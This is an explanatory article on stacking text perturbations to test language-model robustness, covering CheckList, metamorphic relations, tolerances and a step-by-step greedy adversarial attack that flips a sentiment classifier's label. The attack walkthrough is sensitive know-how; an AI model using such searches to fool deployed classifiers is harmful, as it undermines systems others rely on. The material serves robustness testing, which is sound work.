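# Composing perturbations and attacks to test the robustness of language models

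## What does it mean to compose text perturbations?

To test a language model's robustness, testers make a controlled change, called a perturbation, to an input text and check whether the model still responds as it should. The change may be a misspelling, a synonym, an odd line break or a rewording of the whole text. In most tests the right answer stays the same, and the model fails if its answer changes from correct to wrong. Testers have usually applied perturbations one at a time. Composing perturbations, or stacking them, means applying one to the output of another, so that a single text carries several changes.

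### One sentence, three changes

A sentiment classifier, a model that sorts texts by the opinion they express, should label the film review "A charming film with a great cast" as positive. "Positive" is the review's gold label, the answer that counts as correct. *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2021), a survey of the field, defines robustness using gold labels. A model f receives an altered input x′ with gold label y′, and its robust accuracy is the share of altered inputs for which f(x′) = y′.

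Three simple rules can perturb the review. A synonym rule replaces "film" with "movie". A typo rule swaps the last two letters of the third word. A case rule puts everything in capitals.

| Levels of synonym, typo, case | Resulting text |
|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | A charming film with a great cast. |
| (1, 0, 0) | A charming movie with a great cast. |
| (0, 1, 0) | A charming fiml with a great cast. |
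| (0, 0, 1) | A CHARMING FILM WITH A GREAT CAST. |
| (1, 1, 1) | A CHARMING MOVEI WITH A GREAT CAST. |

Each triple in the table is a configuration, which sets the severity level of each perturbation. Level 0 leaves a perturbation out. At level 2, the typo rule might misspell a second word and give "A charmign fiml with a great cast." A composition needs at least two different perturbations, so making the typos more severe doesn't create one.

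Arif, Hartung and colleagues (2026), in *TESTNAV*, a method for searching through configurations, have a compact notation for all this. They write T₁, …, Tₙ for the available perturbations and θᵢ for the level at which Tᵢ acts. A configuration is then the list θ = (θ₁, …, θₙ), and the composed input is

x′ = Tₙ(… T₂(T₁(x)) …),

where each Tᵢ runs at its own level θᵢ, and any Tᵢ at level 0 returns its input unchanged. The formula works from the inside out. With the synonym swap as T₁, the typo as T₂ and the case change as T₃, the review first becomes "A charming movie with a great cast.", then "A charming movei with a great cast.", and then the last row of the table. (The phrase "perturbation order" in the same paper means the number of active perturbations, three in that row. It has nothing to do with which one comes first.)

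The same severity level can mean different things for different perturbations. In Arif and colleagues' experiment on pairs of questions, levels 1 to 5 stand for one to five edits. In their experiments on program code, the levels stand for probabilities, from 0.05 to 0.25 for the "butterfingers" typo perturbation and from 0.1 to 0.7 for the character-case perturbation. So in the configuration (3, 3), each change is at the third step of a scale that somebody chose, and the two changes need not be equally strong.

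What counts as a single perturbation also depends partly on how a tool groups changes to the text. *perturber* (Tran, 2026) describes IBM Research's catalogue of the same name, which has 68 text perturbations, including one entry for "realistic typos". That entry covers keyboard slips, doubled letters, missing spaces and case errors, among other things, though merged words and random capitals also have their own entries. A tester who runs only the realistic-typo entry may therefore, in effect, already be combining perturbations, without being able to set each one separately. Arif, Botoeva and Hartung (2026) raise this problem with robustness benchmarks in general in *TestifAI*, an earlier testing framework from the same group. They say that benchmarks treat both simple changes, such as blur, and compound ones, such as fog, as indivisible units.

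### Rules, attacks and labels

The three rules applied to the review are transformations, which change the text by a fixed procedure without querying the model under test. An adversarial attack queries the model to search for a perturbation that makes that particular model fail. An attack on the review might misspell each word in turn, record the classifier's confidence in "positive" each time, and keep the misspelling that lowers it most. *TextFlint* (Gui, Wang and colleagues, 2021), a robustness toolkit, makes the same distinction between transformations, which run without querying the target model, and attacks, which need its prediction scores.

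An attack and a transformation can produce the same text. If the attack chooses "fiml", its output is identical to the typo rule's, but a failure on that text means something different in each case. A failure under a transformation is evidence about how often a given kind of noise does damage, while a failure under attack shows that damaging noise exists within reach of the search. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) separates the effect of selection from the effect of editing by comparing HotFlip, an attack that uses the model's own gradients to choose replacements, with random substitutions at the same positions in the text.

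Perturbations can also change the gold label. The three changes to the review preserve both its meaning and its label. Replacing "film" with "play" changes the meaning but leaves the label positive. Replacing "charming" with "tedious" and "great" with "dull" changes both, so a robust classifier should change its answer. Wang and colleagues consider the relation between x and x′ separately from the relation between y and y′. This distinction matters more under composition, because the label must be right for the final text and not only after each step alone. TestifAI's score assumes that the original label still holds. It is the fraction of test inputs on which the model remains correct under a configuration, where "correct" means agreeing with the original label y, however many perturbations are active.

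### Why the sequence matters

If the typo rule runs on the review before the synonym swap, "film" becomes "fiml", and the synonym rule finds no thesaurus entry for "fiml" and does nothing. After the case change, the text reads "A CHARMING FIML WITH A GREAT CAST." The configuration is still (1, 1, 1), but only two of the three perturbations changed the text. A tester who looked only at the configuration would wrongly attribute the result to all three.

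The documentation for textacy, a Python library for text processing, warns that some transforms "clobber" the text and make other transforms less effective, so the library applies them in the listed order even when it picks them at random.

Perturbations can also interfere more subtly, when both take full effect but the final text depends on their order. In Tran's example, title-casing "hello world" gives "Hello World", and merging the two words then gives "HelloWorld". Merging first gives "helloworld", which is a single word, so title-casing should then yield "Helloworld". A human reader would hardly notice the difference, but a language model processes text as tokens, short chunks of characters, and a change of capitals can move the boundaries between them.

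Some pairs do commute, meaning that both orders give the same text. Tran's catalogue also has a perturbation that puts the whole text in capitals and another that adds a set number of spaces at the beginning and end. These two commute because neither changes anything that the other depends on or changes. Capitalizing leaves spaces as they are, and adding spaces at the edges does not depend on the case of the letters. In either order, "hello world" becomes "HELLO WORLD" with the same spaces around it.

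It is harder to tell by inspection whether random perturbations commute. Even with the same random seed, a typo generator may pick different letters if an earlier step has lengthened the text. Two edits that look unrelated can therefore fail to commute.

The sequence of perturbations can affect the model's answers as well as the text. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) applied pairs of perturbations to questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark of academic knowledge, and gave them to Qwen3-8B, a fairly small open-weight model. They made sure the second perturbation did not overwrite the first. Accuracy still depended on which came first, in some cases substantially. This case study covers one model and one benchmark, so it shows that sequence effects occur but not how common they are. These effects are reason enough to report the sequence along with the configuration.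 The notation above fixes the sequence by the numbering of the perturbations, so two testers who number them differently can publish results for the "same" configuration that come from different texts.

### Three operations under one name

Software toolkits offer several ways of "combining" perturbations, and only some of them stack anything.

Composing perturbations, in the strict sense, means applying them in sequence. The "Sequential" class in nlpaug, a library of text augmenters, passes the text through one augmenter after another, and "Compose" in AugLy, another augmentation library, applies a list of transforms in the given order. Tran's service has no such class. Each call applies exactly one perturbation, so a user who wants two feeds the output of the first call into the second. With any of these tools, the three rules would turn the review into one sentence with all three changes.

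AugLy's "OneOf" instead picks a single transform from a list, so the review comes back with a typo, a synonym or capitals, but never with two of them. The most misleading class name is probably "CompositeTransformation" in TextAttack, a toolkit for adversarial attacks. The class applies every transformation on its list to the same starting text, gathers the results and removes duplicates. From the review it would return three sentences with one change each, so "composite" describes the list of transformations, not the texts they produce. With several methods enabled, Data-Juicer's *nlpaug_en_mapper*, an operator for augmenting English text, can either run them in sequence on each sample or run them independently and produce separate samples for each.

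Perturbations can also be composed through search, without fixing the combination in advance. An attack takes candidate edits from a pool, queries the model, keeps an edit that brings the model closer to failure, and may repeat the process on the edited text. After a few rounds the text can contain several stacked edits, and the model's responses determine which ones and how many. TextAttack's attacks can stack edits this way by searching over pooled candidates, so the class that pools them is useful even though it doesn't stack edits itself.

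Several libraries also allow a random mixture of these behaviours. The "Sometimes" class in nlpaug runs only part of its pipeline, with a default setting of 0.8, and a textacy user can give each transform its own probability. With three transforms at 50 percent each, one text in eight would receive all three and one in eight would receive none. This is reasonable for producing varied training data, the main purpose of such libraries, but awkward for testing, because the average score blends eight configurations and does not show the effect of any one of them.

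A report that a model lost ten points under "combined perturbations" is hard to interpret without knowing which operation produced the texts. If the software picked one change per text from a pool, the drop gives no information about the changes' joint effects.

### Why anyone stacks them

One reason to compose perturbations is that real text can have several defects at once. A hurried message may have a typo, no capitals and unusual phrasing, and a scanned page can contain many misread characters as well as broken lines. Arif and colleagues write in the TestifAI paper that real inputs "rarely vary along only a single axis". This seems right, though their evidence for text is thin. They cite ReCode, a benchmark with over thirty meaning-preserving transformations which, they say, commonly occur together in inputs that mix code and ordinary language. But test designers chose these transformations,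 and a count of how often real users' texts contain two or more such defects would be better evidence.

The stronger reason is that testing each change alone does not determine what happens when the changes are combined. Suppose a classifier gets 100 reviews right, typos alone make it fail on ten of them, and synonym swaps alone also make it fail on ten. If the same ten reviews fail in both tests, applying both changes might cause only those ten to fail. If the two sets of ten don't overlap, twenty might fail. If the classifier can also handle some reviews with either change alone but not with both, forty could fail. Accuracy on each single test is 90 percent in all three cases. The tester also cannot assume that the two perturbations act independently, since, as the TestifAI paper points out, nobody knows whether they do before testing some pairs.

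When a model fails on a text with four stacked changes, however, a tester cannot tell from that failure alone which change was responsible, and needs the single-change results to interpret it. Enough changes will also make almost any text unreadable, and a failure is then no longer informative. Composed tests are therefore useful alongside single-change tests but are a poor substitute for them.

### From single attacks to combinations

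Early work tested one kind of change at a time. Wang and colleagues list, among others, a 2017 attack that added a distracting sentence to a reading passage, character-level attacks such as HotFlip and DeepWordBug from 2018, and word-substitution attacks such as TextFooler and BERT-ATTACK from 2020. Toolkits released in 2020 and 2021 brought these methods together: CheckList for behavioural tests, TextAttack for attacks, and TextFlint for both transformations and attacks. Gui and colleagues advertised "thousands" of combinations of TextFlint's 80 transformations, but a default run applied each one separately. Image researchers moved to combinations sooner, with AugMix mixing several corruptions into training pictures in 2020 and a study of combined perturbations for self-driving systems in 2021. Researchers turned to combinations of text perturbations mainly in 2026. TestifAI, presented in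 April, predicts the effect of three or four stacked perturbations from tests of one or two, though only one of its five tasks involves language. Brittlebench includes measurements of pairs of perturbations on Qwen3-8B. TESTNAV, which followed in August, searches through all settings of four perturbations on text, code and images, but its language and code models, RoBERTa and CodeGen, date from 2022 or earlier.

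## What should a model do when two behavioural tests are combined?

A behavioural test needs an input and a stated expectation of which outputs count as a pass. The expectation is usually obvious for a single perturbation, but when two are stacked, the tester has to derive it from the expectations for each one, which is not always possible.

### CheckList and its three types of test

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, a method and software tool for behavioural tests, and sorted expectations into three types. CheckList users fill in a grid with linguistic capabilities as rows (such as vocabulary, negation, the handling of names and robustness to typos) and types of test as columns.

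A minimum functionality test is a set of simple inputs with known labels, similar to a unit test in programming. For example, a user can test how a sentiment model handles negation by giving it the sentence "I didn't love the food", which the model should label negative.

An invariance test perturbs a text in a way that should not change the model's prediction. For example, replacing "Cuba" with "Canada" in a tweet to an airline should not change the tweet's predicted sentiment.

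A directional test perturbs a text in a way that should move the model's output in a known direction. If the user adds "You are lame." to the end of the tweet, the predicted sentiment should not become more positive. The expected output can also be a particular label. For example, a model that detects duplicate questions should label "How many people are there in England?" and "What is the population of England?" as duplicates. If the user replaces "England" with "Turkey" in only one of them, the label should change to "not duplicates".

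Templates produce minimum functionality tests in bulk. The template "I {NEGATION} {POS_VERB} the {THING}." has three slots, and CheckList combines every filler for one slot with every filler for the others. Two negations ("didn't", "can't say I"), two verbs ("love", "like") and three things ("food", "flight", "service") give 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 sentences, and ten fillers per slot would give 1,000. Filling a template doesn't compose perturbations, because none of the sentences is a perturbed version of another. But a template sentence can be the starting text for an invariance test, and its label then carries over to the perturbed text.

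Ribeiro and colleagues ran these tests on three commercial sentiment services in November 2019, and on the research models BERT and RoBERTa. The table gives some of the failure rates, in percent.

| Test | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum functionality: negation of a negative at the end of the sentence | 100.0 | 90.4 | 100.0 | 84.8 | 7.2 |
| Invariance: swap two neighbouring characters | 5.6 | 10.2 | 10.4 | 5.2 | 3.8 |
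| Invariance: change a location | 7.0 | 20.8 | 14.8 | 7.6 | 6.4 |
| Directional: add a negative phrase | 0.8 | 34.6 | 5.0 | 0.0 | 13.2 |

A typical sentence in the top row is "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." These figures are now out of date, and they are not averages, because Ribeiro and colleagues chose to present tests with high failure rates.

They also ran a user study in which eighteen people with experience in language processing each spent two hours testing a BERT model that detects duplicate questions. Six worked unaided and found an average of 2.2 bugs they rated as worth fixing. Six who had a list of capabilities found 5.5, and six who had both the list and the template tools found 6.2. The templates raised the number of cases per test from 5 to 198 but added less than one bug per person, so most of the benefit seems to have come from the list. The participants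 wrote only minimum functionality tests, so the study provides no evidence about perturbations. In a separate session of about five hours, the team behind Microsoft's sentiment service used all three types of test, implemented about 20 tests and found many bugs they had not known about.

### Deriving the expectation for a stacked text

Ribeiro and colleagues took the idea for invariance and directional tests from metamorphic testing, a way to check programs when the correct output is hard to determine. In *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) express a metamorphic relation as an implication: if a certain relation holds between two or more inputs, then a certain relation should hold between their outputs. The tester can therefore check a model without gold labels, by comparing its outputs on the original text (the source)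 and the perturbed text (the follow-up).

To compose two relations, the tester uses the follow-up input of the first as the source input of the second. This is possible only if the second relation applies to the input that the first perturbation produces. In their review of the field, *Metamorphic Relation Generation*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) add that changing the order normally gives a different relation, that some pairs can be composed in only one order, and that others cannot be composed at all.

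For tests on text, the combinations work out as follows.

| First perturbation | Second perturbation | Expected output, compared with the original |
|---|---|---|
| Invariance | Invariance | The same |
| Invariance | Directional | Moves in the stated direction, if the first edit leaves alone what the second relies on |
| Directional | Invariance | Moves in the stated direction, if the second edit leaves alone what the first relied on |
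| Directional | Directional, same direction | Moves in that direction |
| Directional | Directional, opposite direction | No expectation |
| Must change the label | Must change the label | The original label if there are only two labels, otherwise no expectation |

Every row assumes that the second relation holds for the text it actually receives, but this assumption can fail even when both tests are invariance tests. Suppose a synonym rule changes "their informal relationship" to "their casual relationship", and a typo rule then swaps two neighbouring letters to produce "their causal relationship", which is a different claim. Either edit would have been harmless on the original text, where the typo rule would only have misspelled "informal".

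Two entries for sentiment analysis in Cho and colleagues' catalogue of relations show how an invariance edit can spoil a directional one. In the first, reversing the case of every letter should not change the sentiment. In the second, putting nouns and adjectives in capitals should make it stronger. If the tester first reverses the case of "The food was terrible.", the result is "tHE FOOD WAS TERRIBLE." The nouns and adjectives are already in capitals, so the second edit does nothing and the tester has no reason to expect stronger sentiment. In the opposite order, "The FOOD was TERRIBLE." becomes "tHE food WAS terrible.", which moves the emphasis from the noun and adjective to the other words. Changing a location and then adding "You are lame." avoids this problem, because the insult has the same effect in a tweet about Canada as in one about Cuba.

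Edits in the same direction reinforce each other. Under one relation in the catalogue, a text should become gradually more positive as the tester adds positive sentences. When the edits are opposed, such as adding "You are brilliant." and then "You are lame.", the final score may be higher than, lower than or equal to the original. The tester can still require the final score to be no higher than the score after "You are brilliant." alone, but must also run the model on that intermediate text.

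The last row of the table applies to the duplicate questions. Replacing "England" with "Turkey" in only one question makes the pair "not duplicates", but replacing it in both gives two questions about the population of Turkey, which are duplicates again. A tester who assumed that combining two edits with the same target label preserves that label would mark a correct model wrong. CheckList includes an invariance test for this case, which changes the same name in both questions.

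It isn't always clear which type a perturbation belongs to. Replacing "tallest" with "highest" in a question about a building should not change the answer, but Cho and colleagues note that replacing "great" with "superb" may raise a sentiment score. Chen and Besenk (2026), in *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models*, insert negative words into texts and expect the label to stay the same, whereas CheckList treats an added negative phrase as a directional edit. These expectations can both be right if the score falls but the label doesn't change. However, one of Chen and Besenk's examples changes "It provides a fresh perspective" to "It provides a fresh, albeit terrible, perspective", which a reader could reasonably call negative. If testers disagree about the expected effect of an edit like this, they will also disagree about the expected result of any combined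 test that includes it.

### Tolerances add up

Many models give a score along with the label, and a tester would not normally worry about a small shift in it. CheckList counts an invariance test as failed only if the prediction changes and its probability shifts by more than 0.1. Its directional sentiment tests also allow a shift of up to 0.1 in the wrong direction.

Let s(x) be the model's score on text x, and let each single test tolerate a shift of ε. If both steps of a stack stay within the tolerance, then

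|s(T₂(T₁(x))) − s(x)| ≤ |s(T₂(T₁(x))) − s(T₁(x))| + |s(T₁(x)) − s(x)| ≤ 2ε.

A composed test therefore needs a tolerance of 2ε, or it can fail a model that passed at both steps. Suppose ε is 0.1 and a model answers "duplicates" when its score is above 0.5. It gives a pair of questions a score of 0.58, then 0.51 after a synonym swap, then 0.43 after a typo. Both steps pass because neither moves the score by more than 0.1, even though the typo changes the prediction. Over the two steps together, the prediction changes and the score moves by 0.15, so the composed test fails at a tolerance of 0.1 and passes at 0.2.

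The allowed change in score grows with each added edit. At ε = 0.1, ten stacked edits could move the score from 1 to 0 without a failure at any step. A tester may decide that this is too generous and limit the total change to 0.1 as well. This is defensible, but it adds a new, stricter requirement, and a model that passes every single-edit test can still fail it.

Free-text answers accumulate drift in a similar way. Cho and colleagues use a model to turn each answer into a vector, and they count two answers as equivalent when the cosine of the angle between their vectors is above 0.8. For relations that require a different answer, the cosine must be below 0.4. A cosine of 0.8 corresponds to an angle of about 37 degrees, so two steps of that size can add up to about 74 degrees, a cosine of 0.28. In the worst case, an answer could therefore pass as equivalent at both steps and still count as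 different from the original.

### Locating the failure in a composed test

Labels that must match exactly leave no room for drift, and a failed test then supports a firmer conclusion. Suppose a composed invariance test fails, so that f(x) ≠ f(T₂(T₁(x))). At least one of these must be true:

- f(x) ≠ f(T₁(x)), so T₁ changed the output on the original text.
- f(T₁(x)) ≠ f(T₂(T₁(x))), so T₂ changed the output on the text that T₁ had already perturbed.

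If both were false, f(x) would equal f(T₁(x)), which would equal f(T₂(T₁(x))), and the test would have passed.

So every such failure is also a failure of a single perturbation on some text, but an ordinary test suite may not include that text. Such a suite applies T₂ to the clean text x and never to T₁(x), so it would not catch a classifier that handles either "movie" or "fiml" in the film review but fails on "movei".

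Errors can also cancel. In the next table, a hypothetical model with two labels correctly classifies the original review as positive, and neither of the two perturbations should change the label.

| Output on T₁(x) | Output on T₂(x) | Output on T₂(T₁(x)) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| positive | positive | negative | Only the composed test fails |
| negative | positive | negative | The test of T₁ and the composed test fail |
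| negative | positive | positive | The test of T₁ fails, the composed test passes |
| negative | negative | positive | Both separate tests fail, the composed test passes |

In the last two rows, T₁ pushes the model to the wrong label and T₂ pushes it back. Simple addition can explain the third row. For example, if T₁ lowers the positive score from 0.60 to 0.45 and T₂ raises it by 0.10, the stacked text scores 0.55, which is above the threshold of 0.5. In the fourth row, each perturbation causes an error alone but the two together do not, which is impossible if their effects on the score simply add. With more than two labels, cancellation is less certain because T₂ may push the model to a third label instead of back to the right one.

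For a longer stack, the tester can find a step that changed the label by querying the model halfway through. If the halfway text still gets the original label, a later step changed it, and if not, an earlier step did. Repeating this takes two extra queries for a stack of four perturbations and four for a stack of sixteen. However, the step found this way may not cause the failure on its own. Suppose the two perturbations in the first row of the table commute, so the stacked text is the same in either order. The label changes when the second perturbation is applied, whether that is T₁ or T₂, so the order determines which one appears to cause a failure that requires both.

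All of this assumes that the model always gives the same output for the same text, but large language models often don't. Cho and colleagues reran 99,099 failed tests nine times each. About 62 percent failed in at least six of the ten runs, but only 28 percent failed in all ten. If a model answers differently on two runs of T₁(x), both single-step comparisons can pass while the composed test fails. The tester should therefore record one output for each text and use it in every comparison, or repeat all the runs.

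### When composed relations find more faults, and when fewer

Software testers met this trade-off well before anyone applied it to language models. Li and colleagues trace it to a 2008 study by Dong and colleagues, in which a composite relation could detect every fault that any of its parts detected. Whether it did so depended on the parts and their order. *A new method for constructing metamorphic relations* (Liu, Liu and Chen, 2012) then proposed composition as a systematic way to get new relations from old ones. According to Li and colleagues' review, it formally defined when relations can be composed, and its composites were normally more efficient than the parts used separately.

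Composed tests are more efficient largely because they need fewer runs. *Testing CPS with Design Assumptions-Based Metamorphic Relations and Genetic Programming* (2024), which covers cyber-physical systems (machines controlled by software), explains that the tester can derive the expected final output by applying the relations in turn to the original output. The system never has to run on the intermediate inputs. Testing four perturbations separately takes five runs per source text, one for the original and one for each perturbation, while testing them as a stack takes two. The composed test could miss half of the faults that the separate tests find and still find more per run, so a composite can be "more cost-effective" even if it "detects fewer faults".

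Whether a composed test misses faults depends partly on how much information its relations preserve. Qiu and colleagues proved sufficient conditions under which composition does not reduce the ability to detect faults. These conditions concern whether the relations' input and output mappings are one-to-one. CheckList's duplicate-question tests show why the output mapping matters. Suppose a typo in one question makes a model wrongly answer "not duplicates", and the tester then also changes "England" to "Turkey". This directional relation maps both possible earlier answers to "not duplicates", so the composed test passes and the typo failure goes undetected. An invariance relation maps each label to itself, so an error in the source output remains detectable as long as the model gets the final text right. Even with one-to-one mappings, however, two errors can cancel on a particular text.

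A loose relation also weakens a composite. Testers call a relation tight if a program is unlikely to satisfy it by chance. In a case study, Liu and colleagues found that composites usually did at least as well as their parts if the parts were about equally tight. For a sentiment model, "the label stays the same" is a fairly tight requirement, while "the score does not rise by more than 0.1" is a loose one that many wrong outputs would satisfy. A tester who combines edits that carry these two requirements can hold the model only to the loose one.

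The only result on a neural network is less favourable to composition. *On the Cost-Effectiveness of Composite Metamorphic Relations for Testing Deep Learning Systems* (Arrieta, 2022) reports preliminary findings on an object-classification model, where composite relations revealed fewer failures than their component relations. Cancellation between perturbations would have this effect, and so would the way failures are counted, since an input that fails two separate tests can fail the composed test only once. The finding may not carry over from images to text, but both mechanisms apply to any classifier.

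This suggests that the best use of composed tests depends on how reliable the model is. If it rarely fails, one composed run can screen several perturbations at once, and the tester needs to check perturbations separately only for the few combinations that fail. If it fails often, more failures will overlap or cancel, and separate runs are worth the extra effort.

### Metamorphic tests on large language models

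Cho and colleagues' study gives an idea of how often such tests fail in practice and how often the failures are real. They searched 1,024 papers, found 44 that defined metamorphic relations for language tasks, and catalogued 191 relations covering 24 tasks. The most common expectation in the catalogue is that the output stays equivalent, and the second most common is that it differs.

Cho and colleagues implemented 36 of the relations and ran about 561,000 tests on GPT-4 (November 2023 version), Llama 3.1 70B and Hermes 2, an open model based on Mixtral. On average, 18 percent of the tests failed (14 percent for GPT-4, 18 for Llama and 21 for Hermes). The rate varied more between tasks than between models, from 12 percent in question answering to 32 percent in relation extraction, where the model has to name the relationship between two entities in a text. All three models date from before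 2025, so the rates do not describe current systems. The tests applied one relation at a time, although they sometimes perturbed both parts of a two-part input, such as a question and its context.

Gold labels in the datasets allowed a comparison between relation-based and conventional tests. In about 27 percent of the tests, the relation held even though the model's answer to the source text was wrong. A model that repeats its mistake passes an invariance test, no matter how many invariance edits are combined. In about 11 percent, the relation failed even though the source answer was right, so a conventional test on the original text would have missed the problem.

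They then checked 967 of the reported failures by hand and judged 62 percent to be genuine and the rest false alarms. They sampled three failures for each combination of model, task and relation, so rare kinds of failure count as much as common ones. Multiplying 18 percent by 0.62 would therefore not give a reliable rate of genuine failures.

The most common cause of false alarms was a perturbation that changed the text too much or too little. One typo rule changed "capital" to "apitpul" in "What is the capital of Chile?", and it is hardly an error for a model not to recognize that word. Other false alarms came from the comparison of answers. In question answering, 31 percent of them arose because the similarity measure treated two ways of saying that the answer was unknown as different answers.

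Stacking edits makes a test more likely to contain an invalid one. If one edit in ten is invalid, and the edits are independent, 19 percent of texts with two edits contain at least one invalid edit. The false alarm rate may not rise by the same amount, since an invalid edit doesn't always change the output, but the tester has more reason to check the meaning of the final text.

Chen and Besenk build an automatic check of meaning and fluency into their tests and count only the failures that pass it. They estimate which words most influence the model's prediction, then rewrite those words. On fine-tuned classifiers of up to about 500 million parameters, these edits produced 2.30 times as many verified failures as heuristic edits did. However, finding the influential words requires using the model under test, which makes their method similar to an adversarial attack.

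## How do adversarial attacks stack edits?

An adversarial attack builds its perturbed text one edit at a time and uses the model's responses to choose each edit. *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) divides such attacks into four interchangeable parts.

- The goal function checks the model's output and decides whether the attack has succeeded. For a classifier, success usually means any wrong label.
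- The constraints reject perturbed texts that have strayed too far, for example because a word has changed its part of speech.
- The transformation takes a text and returns a list of edited versions, such as every version with one word replaced by a synonym.
- The search method queries the model on these candidates and decides which to keep.

The table shows four attacks from the literature in these terms. All four also leave stopwords (common words such as "the" and "with") unchanged.

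| Attack | Goal | Other constraints | Transformation | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | Wrong label | Similar word, same part of speech, similar sentence | Replace a word with one close in meaning | Greedy, most important words first |
| DeepWordBug | Wrong label, or a chosen one | Few characters changed | Insert, delete, replace or swap characters | Greedy, most important words first |
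| HotFlip (word version) | Wrong label | Similar word, same part of speech, few words changed | Replace a word using the model's gradients | Beam search |
| Morpheus | Bad translation | None | Change a word's inflection | Greedy |

To use TextFooler against a translation model, a researcher only has to write a new goal function. Roth, Gao and colleagues likewise conclude in their survey that most attacks that modify individual tokens use the same four parts with different settings.

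### A greedy attack, step by step

Suppose a classifier gives "A charming film with a great cast." a probability of 0.95 for "positive", and an attack like TextFooler tries to push it below 0.5. (The probabilities in this example are invented.)

The search first ranks the words by deleting each one in turn, except stopwords, and querying the model on the remaining text. The probability is 0.70 without "charming", 0.78 without "great", 0.93 without "cast" and 0.94 without "film", so the search will edit "charming" first.

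The transformation then generates four substitutes for "charming". One of them, "charm", is a noun and fails the part-of-speech constraint. The model scores the review 0.96 with "delightful", 0.91 with "enchanting" and 0.66 with "quaint", so the search keeps "quaint". It then tries replacing "great" in the edited review, which scores 0.80 with "superb", 0.75 with "terrific" and 0.46 with "fine". "Fine" flips the label, so the attack stops.

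| Stage | Text | Probability of "positive" | Queries so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | A charming film with a great cast. | 0.95 | 1 |
| Ranking done | A charming film with a great cast. | 0.95 | 5 |
| "Charming" edited | A quaint film with a great cast. | 0.66 | 8 |
| "Great" edited | A quaint film with a fine cast. | 0.46 | 11 |

Each edit acts on the output of the one before, so the attack stacks them. In the strict sense used earlier, this is still a single perturbation, synonym replacement, at severity level 2. It becomes a composition of different perturbations if the search can also use typos or other kinds of edits.

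The attack also doesn't show whether both edits were necessary. "Quaint" alone was not enough, but the search never tested "fine" alone in the original review, which would take one more query.

A greedy search saves queries by skipping most of the possible texts. If a text has W editable words with T substitutes each, there are (T + 1)^W − 1 ways to perturb it. The review has four editable words and three acceptable substitutes for each, which makes 255 texts, of which the attack tried six. With 50 editable words, there would be more than 10³⁰ texts. The search also ranks the words only once, on the original text, although replacing "charming" may change how much "great" affects the model's output.

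Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020), in *Searching for a Search Method*, measured how much these shortcuts weaken attacks. Some of their results for a BERT classifier on Yelp reviews are below, though they are now mainly of historical interest. The success rate is the percentage of attacks that flipped the label.

| Search method | Success, GloVe substitutes | Average queries | Success, HowNet substitutes | Average queries |
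|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy, words in random order | 29.9 | 61 | 72.3 | 279 |
| Greedy, important words first | 33.2 | 187 | 92.3 | 344 |
| Greedy, all words tried each round | 39.5 | 810 | 93.2 | 3,668 |
| Beam search, best eight texts kept | 42.7 | 5,546 | 95.6 | 19,810 |
| Particle swarm, 60 texts evolving together | 47.2 | 20,279 | 96.6 | 62,346 |

The GloVe substitutes were neighbours of the original word in a space of word vectors and had to pass a word-similarity test, while the HowNet substitutes came from a database of word meanings and did not have to pass that test. Switching from GloVe to HowNet substitutes raised the success rate of the ranked greedy search from 33 to 92 percent, far more than any change of search method did. TextAttack's documentation advises against comparing its ready-made attacks directly, since one may succeed more often merely because its constraints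 are looser.

### Which words the search may edit

TextAttack can give the search several transformations to choose from. DeepWordBug uses four kinds of character edit, so after two rounds the review might read "A charmng film with a graet cast.", with a deletion in one word and a swap in another. TextAttack's attack for French models combines synonym substitutions with changes to locations and names.

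TextAttack applies some rules before any transformation runs. These can bar the search from editing stopwords, protected phrases or an entire input field, such as the premise in a task about whether one sentence follows from another. They can also cap the share of words that change. A cap of 10 percent allows two edits in a 20-word text but only one in the seven-word film review, so the attack above would have failed after "quaint".

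Another rule prevents the search from editing a word it has already changed. This keeps words recognizable, but it also rules out some compositions. The misspelling "movei" from the earlier examples needs a synonym swap and a typo in the same word, so an attack under this rule could never produce it. If a classifier failed only on "movei", the attack would miss that failure, however many queries the search made.

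The search method also restricts the pool of transformations. TextAttack's ranked greedy search accepts only transformations that swap or delete words, because it needs a list of word positions to rank. A tester who wants to add a sentence or rephrase the whole text during the attack has to use another search method.

### Similar to which text?

A similarity constraint compares each candidate with a reference text. In TextAttack's *Constraints API Reference*, every constraint has a setting that determines whether the reference is the original text or the most recent text, from which the search generated the candidate.

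Whether a constraint compares each new text with the original or with the previous version matters a great deal once edits accumulate, because perturbed texts can drift. Suppose a constraint requires a cosine similarity of at least 0.90, and every edit produces a text with a similarity of 0.95 to the one before. Every edit passes when compared with the previous text, but the similarity to the original depends on the directions of the changes and can fall below 0.90.

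| Edits | Similarity to previous text | Similarity to original, each change in a new direction | Similarity to original, all changes in the same direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.58 |
| 4 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.30 |

If each change is at right angles to all earlier ones, the similarities multiply, and the text's similarity to the original falls below the threshold at the third edit (0.95³ ≈ 0.86). If the changes all point the same way, the angles add up, and the similarity falls below the threshold at the second edit. An attack may well come closer to this worse case than random edits would, because it selects every edit for the same effect on the model.

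Meaning can also drift through repeated edits to a single word. "Charming" is close to "quaint", "quaint" to "odd" and "odd" to "strange", but a strange film is different from a charming one. The rule against editing a word twice blocks this chain, although a sentence can still drift as the search moves from one word to the next. Comparing each edited text with the original is therefore sensible for a stacked test. TextAttack does this by default when it limits the number of changed words. Even then, the score measures only fidelity, and a text with high fidelity can still have lost its meaning.

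### Three ways to join an attack and a fixed transformation

To test how an attack combines with ordinary noise, such as the case rule that puts the review in capitals, a tester can apply the noise before the attack, after it or during the search. These three tests measure different things.

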